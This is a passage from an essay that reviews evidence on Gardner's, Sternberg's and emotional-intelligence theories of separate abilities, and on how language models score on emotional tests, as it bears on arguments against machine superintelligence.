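In his 2026 interview for a Chinese journal, Gardner says that any informed expert on mental tests will concede that linguistic, logical and spatial faculties are separate, and that strength in one doesn't predict strength or weakness in the others. The faculties are separate in the sense that tests can tell them apart, as in Carroll's model, but strength in one does predict strength in the others. The Thurstones' loadings for verbal and spatial ability imply a correlation of 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36 between the two. On Gardner's own Spectrum tasks, language correlated at 0.29 with spatial ability and 0.25 with logic.

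These correlations don't predict much about any one person. With a correlation of 0.3, about 60 out of every 100 people who are above average with words will be above average at spatial tasks, compared with 50 by chance. But across a whole population, the correlations are enough to produce a general factor, and they contradict Gardner's claim that one ability doesn't predict another at all.

Gardner can't blame the tests here, because in the same interview he says that paper-and-pencil tests are acceptable for language and logic and "perhaps" for spatial ability, though not for the other intelligences. RIOT IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind* quotes an earlier, more accurate passage in which he acknowledges that tests of different faculties, such as space and language, generally correlate positively.

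Gardner also says in the interview that no experiment or set of experiments could prove the theory right or wrong. He compares it to work in geology, astronomy and evolutionary biology, where scientists draw together evidence from many sources. He is right that science doesn't have to be experimental, but geologists could still test plate tectonics by measuring whether the sea floor gets older with distance from the ridges where it forms, and it does. Measuring whether musical people are good at geometry can likewise provide evidence for or against Gardner's theory without an experiment.

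Waterhouse quotes a 1993 text in which Gardner and Joseph Walters wrote that if appropriate assessments found a significant correlation among the faculties, their "supposed independence" would be "invalidated". Davis and colleagues make a prediction that is much harder to refute in the 2011 handbook chapter. They say only that people with an aptitude in one intelligence "will not necessarily" have a comparable aptitude in another, which is consistent with any correlation short of a perfect one.

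Despite what he says about experiments, Gardner does tell his interviewer what would change his mind:

- If he became convinced that two intelligences were highly correlated, he might merge them. His example is musical and spatial ability.
- If logical ability turned out to be different from mathematical ability, he would split logical-mathematical intelligence in two.
- If there were a "central intelligence entity" that routinely combined the intelligences, he would be prepared to revise the theory. He doesn't object to the idea that some part of the brain, such as the frontal lobes, integrates them.

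These conditions are hard to meet. Musical and spatial ability correlated at only 0.12 in the Spanish children, so Gardner has picked one of the pairs least likely to count against his theory. More importantly, a general factor doesn't require merging any two intelligences, since Carroll's model has a general factor and still keeps the broad abilities distinct. A central entity that coordinates the intelligences is also different from g, which describes how scores correlate across people rather than how one person's abilities work together on a task. The positive manifold could therefore be as strong as Spearman believed without meeting any of Gardner's three conditions.

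This makes the current version of the theory hard to refute, but less useful for arguing that machines can't be smarter than humans. If the intelligences can correlate moderately with one another, as Gardner's conditions allow, then the theory is compatible with a general factor, and the first step of the pluralist objection doesn't follow from it. The 1993 version would support that step, but researchers have repeatedly found the correlations that Gardner and Walters said would invalidate it, at least for language, logic and space.

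## How Sternberg's analytical, creative and practical abilities fared when they were tested

Unlike Gardner, Sternberg wrote a test of his own theory. The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test has twelve parts. Each of his three abilities is tested with three multiple-choice parts (one each with words, numbers and figures) and an essay. As Sternberg describes them, the analytical questions resemble an ordinary intelligence test, with number series and patterns to complete. For the creative questions, students suppose that money falls off trees and solve analogies on that basis, or do sums with an invented operation called "flix". For the practical ones, they plan a route around an amusement park or work out the cost of tickets to a ball game.

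If the three abilities are distinct, scores on the twelve parts should form three clusters, and each ability should predict some success that the other two do not. How distinct the abilities have to be is less clear. The same mental components serve all three, which could produce high correlations, but *Academic and practical intelligence* (Grigorenko, Meier and colleagues, 2004), which Sternberg co-wrote, holds that differences between tasks and settings can make the correlations "positive, trivial, or, in principle, negative". No correlation could refute a theory that allows all of these. The pluralist objection is easier to test, because it requires correlations near zero.

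### Three abilities or one

In Sternberg's first analysis, 326 high-school students took all twelve parts of the test, and he found three uncorrelated factors. But their schools had all identified them as gifted, by various standards, and selecting people for high ability tends to make a general factor harder to detect. The lack of correlation also depended on the essays, because the multiple-choice parts correlated substantially with one another, whichever ability they were meant to measure.

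Sternberg and his colleagues then gave only the multiple-choice parts to more than 3,200 students in the United States, Finland and Spain. A model with three correlated abilities fitted better than one with just a general factor.

In *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g*, Chooi, Long and Thompson (2014) ran a more detailed comparison, in which 343 students from two universities answered 36 multiple-choice questions. Scores for the three abilities correlated with one another at 0.57 to 0.64, which is high for scales of twelve questions each. The practical score correlated at 0.59 with college admission test scores, although Sternberg designed it to capture what such tests leave out.

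Chooi and colleagues compared nine models of the answers. In the table, chi-square measures the gap between the data and a model's predictions, so lower is better. A useless extra parameter typically lowers it by about 1. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit, and 0.95 or more usually counts as good.

| Model | Parameters | Chi-square | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| g only | 72 | 771.5 | 0.89 |
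| Analytical, creative and practical factors | 75 | 740.0 | 0.91 |
| Verbal, quantitative and figural factors | 75 | 738.7 | 0.91 |
| Nine unrelated factors, one per subtest | 72 | 1483.3 | 0.46 |
| Nine subtest factors under g | 81 | 692.1 | 0.93 |
| Nine subtest factors under Sternberg's three abilities | 84 | 691.6 | 0.93 |
| Nine subtest factors under three kinds of content | 84 | 674.1 | 0.94 |
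| Nine subtest factors under Sternberg's abilities, with g on top | 84 | 691.6 | 0.93 |
| g only, with modifications | 77 | 663.3 | 0.95 |

The model with unrelated factors fits far worse than any other, so these skills are clearly not independent. A model with Sternberg's three abilities fits better than one with g alone, lowering chi-square by 31.5 for three extra parameters, but sorting the questions by content (words, numbers and figures) improves the fit just as much. In models that also account for the nine subtests, replacing g with Sternberg's abilities lowers chi-square by only 0.5, whereas replacing it with the three kinds of content lowers it by 18. These students' answers therefore give some reason to divide intelligence by content, as Gardner and many psychologists who accept g do, but little reason to divide it Sternberg's way.

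The best model was g with five extra parameters. Researchers usually choose such modifications by looking at where the plain model fails, so some of the improvement may be luck. The paper's title is a little too simple, since g alone doesn't explain everything in the answers.

Chooi and colleagues also report a result in Sternberg's favour. His three factors together explained 22% of the variance in college grades, compared with 14% for the modified g model. But they had college grades for only 126 students, and three predictors will nearly always explain more variance than one, partly by chance. The students' total scores correlated with their college grades at 0.31 and their analytical scores alone at 0.32, so including the creative and practical questions in the total didn't improve the prediction.

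Other psychologists had already raised similar doubts. Nathan Brody reanalysed Sternberg's data in 2003, then published a rejoinder, *What Sternberg should have concluded*, the same year. RIOT IQ, a company that sells an intelligence test, cites Brody's reanalysis to support its statement that such data often contain a general factor and no distinct practical one. Koke and Vernon's *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) as a measure of academic achievement* (2003) likewise contrasts Sternberg's claim that the test doesn't measure general intelligence with significant correlations in data he published in 1996.

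Sternberg replies that the multiple-choice format is to blame. In later work he found that multiple-choice tests cluster together whatever they are supposed to measure, and he thinks creative and practical abilities need other kinds of test, such as writing stories. His reply is reasonable, but it undermines his own international study, which used only multiple-choice questions.

Test format could also explain why his other tests form separate clusters. In Russia, Grigorenko and Sternberg tested 511 schoolchildren and more than 800 of their parents, and found clear analytical, creative and practical factors. The creative scores came from two pieces of writing, each marked in three ways, so marks for the same piece were bound to correlate. The practical measure relied partly on people's ratings of their own skills. These differences in format, as much as differences in ability, may have produced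 the three factors.

### Practical intelligence at work

Much of Sternberg's case for practical intelligence concerns *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people need in a job but nobody explicitly teaches. In one test for salespeople, a showroom is overstocked with a cheap photocopier that isn't selling. Test-takers rate several ways of selling the stock. Scores on such tests typically depend on how closely the ratings match those of experts.

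Sternberg reports that scores on tacit-knowledge tests for academics and for managers correlate with each other at about 0.5, but that neither correlates with IQ. He also says that these tests predict job performance at least as well as IQ does. If he is right, there is a second general factor for practical matters that ordinary tests do not measure.

*Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (Gottfredson, 2003) concluded that the evidence "collapses" on close examination. Gottfredson accused Sternberg and his colleagues of reporting results selectively and ignoring contrary findings. They had developed tests for more than two dozen occupations, but she found studies of how tacit knowledge relates to other variables in only five, and most of those studies were poorly documented. In her view, so few studies could not displace general intelligence (g), whatever their results. *Our research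 program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence* (Sternberg, 2003) defended the research, and Gottfredson published a rejoinder.

Sternberg's 2005 review repeats the claims and adds a study of 562 people in the military. A test of tacit knowledge about military leadership predicted ratings of their effectiveness as leaders, while an intelligence test didn't predict them significantly. But people in the same line of work have often gone through similar schooling and selection, so they may differ less in IQ than the general population does, which would weaken any correlation with IQ. A tacit-knowledge test for managers didn't predict the ratings either. This is to be expected if the tests mostly measure knowledge of a particular job, but harder to explain if they measure a general practical ability.

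Sternberg is also inconsistent about the correlation with IQ. In 2004 he and his colleagues, including Grigorenko, described it as sometimes positive, often absent and sometimes negative, but in 2005 he wrote that there isn't one.

### Predicting college grades

The Rainbow Project is better evidence that Sternberg's tests add something. The College Board, which runs the SAT college admission test, paid for the project, and the main results appeared in *The Rainbow Project* (2006). To test creative ability, students wrote captions for cartoons, told stories based on collages of pictures, and wrote stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers" (Sternberg, Bonney and colleagues, *WICS*, 2012). To test practical ability, they watched short films of everyday problems, such as asking for a reference from a professor who doesn't seem to recognise them, and rated possible responses.

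The analysis covered 793 students at eight four-year institutions and five community colleges. Adding the new tests to the SAT roughly doubled the share of variance in first-year grades that the researchers could explain. The tests also reduced but did not eliminate the average differences between ethnic groups.

This is an impressive gain, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Sternberg directed the study himself, as Education Week (2003) reported, so it wasn't an independent test of his theory.
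- The full set of tests took two to four hours, so each student took only a randomly chosen part of it.
- The researchers pooled grades from colleges with different standards, so an A from an easy college counted the same as an A from a demanding one. Sternberg and colleagues say that the results became stronger when they corrected for this.
- The doubling is relative to the SAT alone. Colleges also see applicants' school grades, and once the researchers included these, SAT scores no longer made a separate contribution. Sternberg and colleagues report that the new tests still added substantially to SAT scores and school grades together.

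Even if other researchers replicated the gain, it might not come from separate kinds of intelligence. *WICS* itself notes that school grades predict well partly because they reflect motivation and conscientiousness. Answers about how to deal with a professor or a difficult roommate may reflect these traits too. *Prediction of 4-year college student performance using cognitive and noncognitive predictors* (2009) found that admission tests and school grades predicted college performance better when combined with situational judgment tests and questions about people's backgrounds. It classes both of these additions as *noncognitive*.

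The Rainbow tests formed three factors. Two were creative and practical performance, but the third combined the multiple-choice tests of all three abilities instead of isolating analytical ability. Carroll's hierarchical model includes a general factor, g, but also allows other abilities to predict things that g doesn't, so a better prediction of grades isn't enough to rule out a general factor.

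### Herbal medicine in Kenya, hunting in Alaska

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and employees in industrialised countries. In *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, Sternberg (2001) reports a study of 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya. Most of them had parasitic infections at any given time, and they used herbal medicines about once a week on average. The researchers tested whether the children could identify these medicines and knew where they came from, what they were for and how much to take.

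Knowledge of herbs did not correlate with a test of abstract reasoning, and it had a significant negative correlation with tests of vocabulary. The correlations with academic measures were still trivial or negative after the researchers adjusted for family wealth and status. Sternberg (2002), in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, suggests that g may reveal more about Western schooling, in which children study many subjects at once, than about the structure of human abilities. He points out that for much of history, children learned a single trade as apprentices.

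This negative correlation is the strongest evidence in Sternberg's work against a general factor, because knowledge of herbs was a useful skill. But Sternberg's own explanation is that many families expected their children to farm and didn't much value school, so children who spent more time learning about herbs spent less on schoolwork, and vice versa. That would produce a negative correlation even if the same children could have learned either quickly.

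Sternberg argues that every intelligence test measures expertise that people have developed, in reply to the objection that knowing about herbs is knowledge and not intelligence. Vocabulary is learned, and scores on abstract reasoning have risen too fast from one generation to the next for genes to explain the rise. He has a point, but it applies to both sides. If what children have had the chance to learn affects every score, the presence or absence of a correlation can't prove whether two abilities share a cause or are separate.

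In Alaska, Grigorenko and colleagues studied 261 adolescents from six mostly Yup'ik villages and the town of Dillingham. They wrote a test of local knowledge with residents' help. One question describes a freshly shot ptarmigan, a bird like a grouse, with a pouch full of food, which is a sign that a storm is coming. Adults and other adolescents also judged who were the best thinkers and, among the boys, the best hunters. The hunting ratings correlated at 0.39 and 0.35 with the two halves of the local knowledge test, but did not correlate with any of the conventional intelligence tests.

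After allowing for measurement error, local knowledge correlated at only 0.27 with abstract reasoning and 0.19 with vocabulary. But these figures combine two groups with different upbringings. Village adolescents knew more about hunting and fishing, while those in Dillingham had larger English vocabularies, and combining the groups lowers the correlations. In the villages alone, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.66, about the same as the 0.64 between abstract reasoning and vocabulary. Grigorenko and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the result should be replicated before it is given much weight. Still, it is the opposite of the Kenyan result, and it comes from the places where the practical knowledge mattered most.

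These studies show that tests of practical knowledge can predict things that IQ tests miss. They don't show that scores on the two kinds of test are generally unrelated, since the correlation was negative in one group of villagers and strongly positive in another.

### Adaptive intelligence

Grigorenko and colleagues acknowledge that the dispute over g "easily degenerates into a semantic one". They argue that a general factor usually appears if researchers define intelligence narrowly, but that it disappears, or is less general, if they define it broadly. Sternberg has since put more weight on the definition. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes general intelligence from adaptive intelligence, and asks how a species with so much general intelligence can be so destructive to itself. One possible answer is that general intelligence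 has nothing to do with biological adaptation. Another is that it helps individuals adapt but not the species. He also asks whether what the West calls intelligence is intelligence at all.

Test scores can't show what should count as intelligence. Even if every mental test correlated with every other, Sternberg could still argue that what they share shouldn't be called intelligence if it helps people get into good colleges while humans ruin their environment.

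Sternberg's work is weak evidence that analytical, creative and practical abilities are separate in humans, so it is also weak support for an argument against a single scale for AI. Even if the abilities were separate, there would be three scales instead of one, and a machine could be ahead of people on all three. Tacit knowledge may be hard for a machine to acquire because people often don't put it into words, but this difficulty in learning would exist even if human abilities were perfectly correlated.

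People who argue against machine superintelligence can define intelligence as successful adaptation and refuse to call a machine intelligent however many tests it passes, but the machine could still outperform people at science, business or war. The definition doesn't clearly favour humans either, since Sternberg starts from the claim that our own species is adapting badly.

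## Emotional intelligence as an ability and as a claimed human advantage

Many people who accept that machines are better at arithmetic and chess expect humans to remain better at dealing with feelings. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* lists empathy and active listening among the skills that generative AI currently has no potential to replace. Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management put empathy first in EPOCH, their acronym for human capabilities that make up for AI's limitations. The psychologist Anat Perry titled a 2023 commentary *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. Even AlphaGalileo's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a press release about machines doing well at emotional tasks, describes education, coaching and conflict management as "thought to be reserved for humans".

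Emotional intelligence supports the pluralist objection only if it is largely independent of other abilities and humans remain better at it than machines. The evidence on both points depends heavily on what counts as emotional intelligence.

### Rating oneself and taking a test

Some measures of emotional intelligence are self-report questionnaires, and others are ability tests. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, gave both kinds to 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The questionnaire had 28 statements such as "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions". People's ratings of their own emotional skill were almost unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of −0.07).

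*Emotional Intelligence: Some Research Findings and Remaining Questions* (Joseph and Newman, 2015) reports a similar mismatch. Women outscore men on ability tests by about half a standard deviation, but men and women rate themselves almost identically.

Many questionnaires follow Goleman's broad version of emotional intelligence, which Joseph and Newman call a "grab bag of everything that is not cognitive ability". Joseph, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does Self-Reported Emotional Intelligence Predict Job Performance?*, found that these questionnaires overlap strongly with the standard personality traits of conscientiousness, emotional stability and extraversion. They also overlap with people's confidence in their competence and their self-rated performance, and to some extent with general mental ability and tested emotional skill.

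Yet the questionnaires predict job performance better than the tests do. The table shows how much of the variance in job performance each kind of measure explains beyond general intelligence and personality. The figures come from two meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies.

| Measure | Joseph and Newman, 2010 figures | O'Boyle and colleagues, 2011 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests, all jobs | 0.2% | 0.4% |
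| Ability tests, jobs that require managing emotions | 1.5% | not given |
| Broad self-report questionnaires | 14.2% | 6.8% |

Goleman's claims about success at work probably get most of their support from the bottom row, but that row is weak evidence about emotional skill. A questionnaire that asks whether people are diligent, confident and good at what they do should predict job performance. It would also be useless for comparing people with machines, since any chatbot can agree that it is sensitive to other people's feelings, whether or not it is.

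The extra 0.2% in the top row is close to nothing, and even the 1.5% for jobs such as customer service corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12. Joseph and Newman's 2010 meta-analysis also found that people with higher ability emotional intelligence performed slightly worse in jobs that involve little emotional work. However, O'Boyle, Humphrey and colleagues, in *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2010), report correlations of 0.24 to 0.30 between job performance and three kinds of emotional-intelligence measure, and conclude that the results support the overall validity of emotional intelligence.

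These findings are compatible. A measure with a correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of the variance in performance by itself, but if it overlaps with intelligence and personality, most of this can disappear once researchers control for them. Ability tests do somewhat better at school. *Emotional Intelligence Predicts Academic Performance* (MacCann, Double and Minbashian, 2019) found a correlation with academic performance of 0.24 for ability tests and 0.12 for self-ratings.

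These findings undercut the popular picture of emotional intelligence as a second intelligence that rivals IQ and is largely independent of it. Emotional skill may still be important, because job ratings and school grades leave out most of what people use it for, such as keeping friends.

### Who decides the right answer

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. Its original version had 141 questions about four skills: perceiving emotions in faces and pictures, using emotions to help with thinking, understanding how emotions blend and change, and managing them in oneself and others.

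Unlike an arithmetic question, a question about feelings may not have an answer that anybody can check. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who suppresses their anger when a supervisor criticises them. This is a good way to handle the emotion if the person wants to stay on good terms with the supervisor, but perhaps not if they want to protect their self-esteem.

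The MSCEIT's designers first dealt with this problem by consensus scoring, in which an answer is worth the proportion of people who choose it. If 75% of people say a face looks sad, that answer scores 0.75. The designers reasoned that emotions have evolved and that people broadly share them, so the majority should usually be right.

Scoring each answer by the share of people who chose it can give lower scores to the people who read emotions better. Suppose a photograph shows a fake smile, which 80% of people take for happiness and 20% recognize as fake. The people who were fooled get 0.8, and the people who weren't get 0.2. Fiori and colleagues use fake smiles to make this point, since hardly anyone except a few experts can reliably spot them.

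The designers also offered expert scoring, which works in the same way but counts only the answers of emotion researchers. This does little to solve the problem, because the experts rarely saw things on the MSCEIT that the public missed. Scores under the two systems correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 for the different parts of the test, compared with only 0.26 for an earlier version. Fiori and colleagues suspect that the designers got the experts and the public to agree by choosing easier questions.

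Their own results fit this suspicion. They analysed the answers of 729 French-speaking Belgians with item response theory, a method that estimates how hard each question is and the ability levels at which it distinguishes people. The test worked best for people more than one standard deviation below average and could hardly distinguish average people from excellent ones. On 43 of the 50 questions about perceiving emotions, the most common answer was that the emotion wasn't present, so people often earned the highest mark by giving that answer.

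Mayer and colleagues accepted much of this criticism when they revised the test. For the MSCEIT 2, eight psychologists who had published research on emotions received manuals that summarised the relevant findings. They scored each answer, discussed their disagreements, and dropped questions they couldn't agree on. The questions about managing emotions now ask for an effective way to reach a stated emotional outcome, which should resolve cases like the angry employee.

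This is a real improvement, but the test is still imprecise for high scorers. By its designers' figures, someone who scores 130 could have a true level anywhere from about 115 to 145. The old and new versions also agree less than one might expect. When 221 people took both, their overall scores correlated at 0.69 after correcting for unreliability and the sample's narrow range of scores. The corrected correlation was 0.93 for understanding emotions but 0.41 for perceiving them. The old test probably measured some things besides emotional intelligence, including how readily people choose the ends of a five-point scale. Much of the older research on ability emotional intelligence used that test, so its results deserve some caution.

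### Emotional intelligence and g

In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues, including Joseph and Newman, gave 688 students the MSCEIT along with conventional tests of reasoning, knowledge, quantitative skill and spatial ability. Of the several models of the scores they compared, the best was hierarchical, with emotional intelligence as a broad ability under g, alongside the conventional abilities.

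*A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated the analysis with other tests because of the doubts about the MSCEIT. The 830 participants judged emotions from photographs of eyes, answered questions about short written scenarios, and took two conventional tests, one of verbal reasoning and one with series of letters and numbers. All ten correlations among the five tests were positive. The three emotional tests had an average correlation of 0.50 with one another and 0.38 with the two conventional tests.

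A model with only g fitted these data poorly, which is evidence that emotional intelligence isn't just general intelligence applied to emotional questions. A model with emotional intelligence as a broad ability under g fitted well. Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.70 on g and fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.74, so the two abilities should correlate at 0.70 × 0.74 ≈ 0.52.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) pooled 60 articles and found an average correlation between broad abilities of 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the method. If Evans and colleagues' result is right, emotional intelligence is about as separate from reasoning as the conventional abilities are from each other, or slightly more so.

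There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.70. The study used only two conventional tests, which covered few of the abilities g is supposed to include, and in the fitted model verbal reasoning was identical to g. The emotional tests also had a higher average correlation with verbal reasoning (0.45) than with the letter and number series (0.32). Reading about a quarrel and picking the best response takes skill with words as well as feelings, so some of the apparent link between emotional and general intelligence may be due to language skill.

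The pluralist also has better evidence in Bryan and Mayer (2021), which pooled 87 studies and found a clear distinction between abilities that concern people, such as emotional and social intelligence, and abilities that concern things, such as spatial and quantitative reasoning. Mayer and colleagues even say that spatial and emotional intelligence "hardly correlate at all". A correlation near zero would be a serious exception to the simple hierarchical model, and would fit the everyday impression that engineers are about as good as anyone else at consoling people.

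Skill with people may thus be nearly independent of skill with shapes, but it isn't independent of verbal ability or reasoning. The pluralist objection depends on abilities being separate in general, so one nearly independent pair isn't enough to support it.

The evidence that emotional intelligence is a single ability is also mixed. In the norming sample for the MSCEIT 2, a one-factor model fitted worse than a four-factor model. Understanding and managing emotions correlated at 0.91, which makes them almost the same thing, but perceiving emotions correlated with the other three skills at only 0.52 to 0.57. Mayer and colleagues consider whether perception might be a separate broad ability, but want evidence from other tests first.

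### Gardner's objection to the tests

Gardner rejects this evidence. In his 2026 interview for a Chinese journal, he says he "would not take seriously" any test that claims to measure interpersonal or intrapersonal intelligence. He thinks multiple-choice and short-answer questions mostly show how good people are at taking tests. He would rather rely on people who know a child well, such as parents, teachers and coaches, and on the child's own account if the child has good self-knowledge.

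Gardner may be right about the limits of the tests. Choosing the best of four replies to a grieving friend is easier than thinking of one, and much easier than saying it well while the friend is crying. But in the same interview, he says that Goleman's work has given the two personal intelligences a place in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. They owe that place to tests like the MSCEIT, since Goleman's broad version of emotional intelligence consists mostly of personality traits. If nobody should take such tests seriously, they can't help establish the personal intelligences.

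Rejecting the tests also weakens the case for using emotional intelligence as an argument against superintelligence. It discards the evidence that machines do well, but also most of the evidence about whether this ability is separate from others and how much people differ in it. The critic must then rely on the impressions of people who know the person being judged, and people can form impressions of a machine too.

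### Language models on emotional tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five established ability tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In one question, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. The four possible reactions include arguing with the colleague and stealing an idea back, and the best answer is for Michael to talk to his superior.

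The six models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. All six are now old, and several were small or cheap even when new, so current systems would probably score higher on such tests.

However, this comparison with average people doesn't show how the models would do against the best counsellors or diplomats. The five tests were also written, and covered understanding and managing emotions, the skills that correlate so highly on the MSCEIT 2, but not perceiving emotions in faces, voices and posture. When a written test describes a cue such as a trembling lip, the model doesn't have to notice it.

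How the tests are scored matters here too. On a test with pure consensus scoring, nobody can do better than by always agreeing with the majority, so a machine could match the typical human view but never demonstrate superhuman insight. A language model, which learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, should be unusually good at guessing what most people would say. Expert scoring leaves more room for real understanding, but the ceiling is still what the experts know. (Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine at all is a wider problem, and not one specific to emotions.)

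In the other half of their study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT write new versions of the five tests, then gave the old and new versions to more than 400 people. Writing a question is harder than choosing an answer because the writer has to invent a believable situation, a good response, and bad responses that will tempt people who understand emotions less well.

In the AlphaGalileo press release, Schlegel said the generated tests "proved to be as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests". In the article, however, Schlegel and colleagues report that the old and new versions did not meet the statistical standard for equivalence on clarity, realism, variety of content, internal consistency or correlations with two other tests. They add that all the differences were small, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

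People's scores on the original and generated versions correlated at 0.46. Short tests contain a lot of random error, which lowers the correlation even between two versions of the same test. One of the short tests that Evans and colleagues used had a reliability of about 0.65, so two perfectly matched tests with that reliability would correlate at only about 0.65. ChatGPT's questions evidently measured much of what the originals did, though probably not all of it.

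Schlegel and colleagues conclude that language models can produce responses consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how people regulate them. This wording is sensible because it describes what the models can do and leaves open whether they feel anything.

Language models have done worse on other tests. Sahand Sabour and colleagues wrote 400 new questions for *EmoBench* (2024), many of which require working out what somebody feels when the situation is misleading or involves mixed emotions. The models they tested, including GPT-4, scored well below the average person. ChatGPT-4 was also among the models that beat people in the study by Schlegel and colleagues, so the difference can't be entirely due to newer models. This suggests that doing well on established tests doesn't guarantee doing well on trickier ones. But the models tested in *EmoBench* are several generations old, so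 their failure is poor evidence of a permanent human advantage.

### When people judge the empathy

If multiple-choice tests are too artificial, researchers can instead ask people to describe something that really happened to them and judge the replies. Several experiments have done this.

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) gave people replies written by either a chatbot or a human, and independently varied whether the replies were labelled as AI or human. People felt more heard when the chatbot had written the reply, but the AI label made them feel less heard regardless of who had written it.

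In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of labelling replies as human or AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but participants who were told that theirs came from a person rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who knew it came from an AI. Even suspecting that the supposed human had used AI lowered the ratings. The label's effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, rather than understanding of the situation. Participants also tended to choose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement.

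An AI wrote all the replies, so a difference in skill can't explain the result. The participants were responding to what they believed about the author. The words "I'm so sorry, I can imagine how much that hurt" mean more to a reader when someone actually feels sorry.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare AI replies with human ones across four experiments. In one experiment, trained crisis-line responders wrote the human replies. The evaluators preferred the AI replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

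The finding by Ovsyannikova and colleagues is consistent with the study by Rubin and colleagues, who kept the words the same and changed only the label. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared differently worded responses, and the AI's were apparently better by enough to outweigh any penalty for the label. Their evaluators were also bystanders rather than the people in trouble, and a bystander may care less about whether the author means it.

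All of these experiments used brief written exchanges. A machine that can write one excellent message might still do badly over months, for instance by agreeing too readily with a person who needs to hear that they're wrong. People may also prefer replies that aren't good for them. And a crisis responder's skill lies partly in listening, timing and tone of voice, which written replies hardly involve. The experiments therefore don't show that AI is better than people at emotional support in general, but they count against the idea that machines can't produce convincing empathy, because machines have already outperformed untrained people and some professionals at one form of it.

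### Skill and concern

Someone who thinks that empathy will always be human can reply that these results don't measure what matters, which is whether anybody cares. On this view, a machine that picks the right words still doesn't care. Perry, for example, argues that people have limited time and emotional energy, so choosing to give some of it to a friend shows that the friend matters to them. A chatbot could give the same reply to a million people at once, so its attention doesn't show that any of them is special.

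This is a good explanation of why the AI label lowers ratings, and it may well be right about what people want. It assumes that current machines don't feel concern, which Gardner also suspects in his remarks about the personal intelligences. But even if they don't, that isn't enough to support the pluralist objection.

Emotional intelligence could mean the skill that the tests measure, which is recognising what people feel, knowing why, and knowing what would help. That skill is an ability, and psychologists have evidence of how it relates to other abilities. Machines can have it without feeling anything, and they already do better than the average person on written tests. Emotional intelligence could also mean felt concern, which machines may lack altogether. But felt concern isn't an ability in the sense that matters here, and the psychometric evidence has no bearing on it. The MSCEIT doesn't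 measure how much people care, so no correlation between its scores and spatial reasoning could show that caring is a separate kind of intelligence.

In people too, understanding emotions is separate from caring about others. A father may love his daughter deeply and have no idea what to say when she is upset. Joseph and Newman mention preliminary evidence that understanding emotions makes it easier to mistreat others, and a successful con artist has to be good at reading people even though he doesn't care about them.

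A critic could argue that emotional skill requires feeling, and that perhaps only someone who has grieved can really tell what a grieving person needs. That is a reasonable hypothesis about how people acquire the skill, but if it were true of machines, a machine that had never grieved would give worse replies, at least in difficult cases or over a long time. Researchers could test this, and so far studies of short written replies have found the opposite.

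Salovey and Mayer's definition of emotional intelligence includes monitoring one's own emotions, which requires having emotions. Joseph and Newman cite a criticism that the original MSCEIT doesn't test this ability even in people, since it leaves out perceiving and regulating one's own emotions. Such self-management is also an odd sort of human advantage, because controlling her temper helps a negotiator, but a machine with no temper doesn't need the skill.

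The label effect gives the critic a more practical argument. If the task is to make someone feel that another being cares about them, and they know they are talking to a machine, the machine may fail however well it writes. This limit matters for jobs such as nursing and counselling. But it depends on what the audience believes, and it would disappear if people stopped minding or didn't know. It also doesn't stop the machine from using the rest of the skill, such as predicting how a crowd, a customer or an opponent will react.

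## Why a general factor in humans does not settle the matter for other minds

Most of the human abilities that psychologists have measured well are not separate, so the first step of the pluralist objection is weak. But a general factor in people does not imply that machines will have one too, or that it would show which of them are smarter than us. That inference treats a fact about people as a fact about minds in general. The second step of the objection makes the same mistake when it holds that if human abilities are separate, so are the abilities of any mind.

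### What g is a fact about

The general factor, g, describes how people differ from one another. In a town where everyone was an exact copy of one woman, memories included, scores on a set of mental tests would differ only by luck. The tests would not correlate, and factor analysis would find no g, yet every resident would reason as well as the original woman. If a few thousand ordinary strangers then moved in, g would appear, although the first residents' minds had not changed.

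*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two things that people call g. Psychometric g summarizes the correlations between tests and is well established. Psychological g would be an actual property of minds or brains that explains those correlations, and its existence is much more controversial.

A single AI system therefore has no psychometric g, just as a single person has none. A collection of AI systems might have one, depending on how the systems differ, and we can find out only from their scores. The human finding may still be a clue, because if we knew why people's abilities correlate, we could ask whether the same cause operates in machines. Psychologists have at least four explanations for this correlation.

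### A common cause

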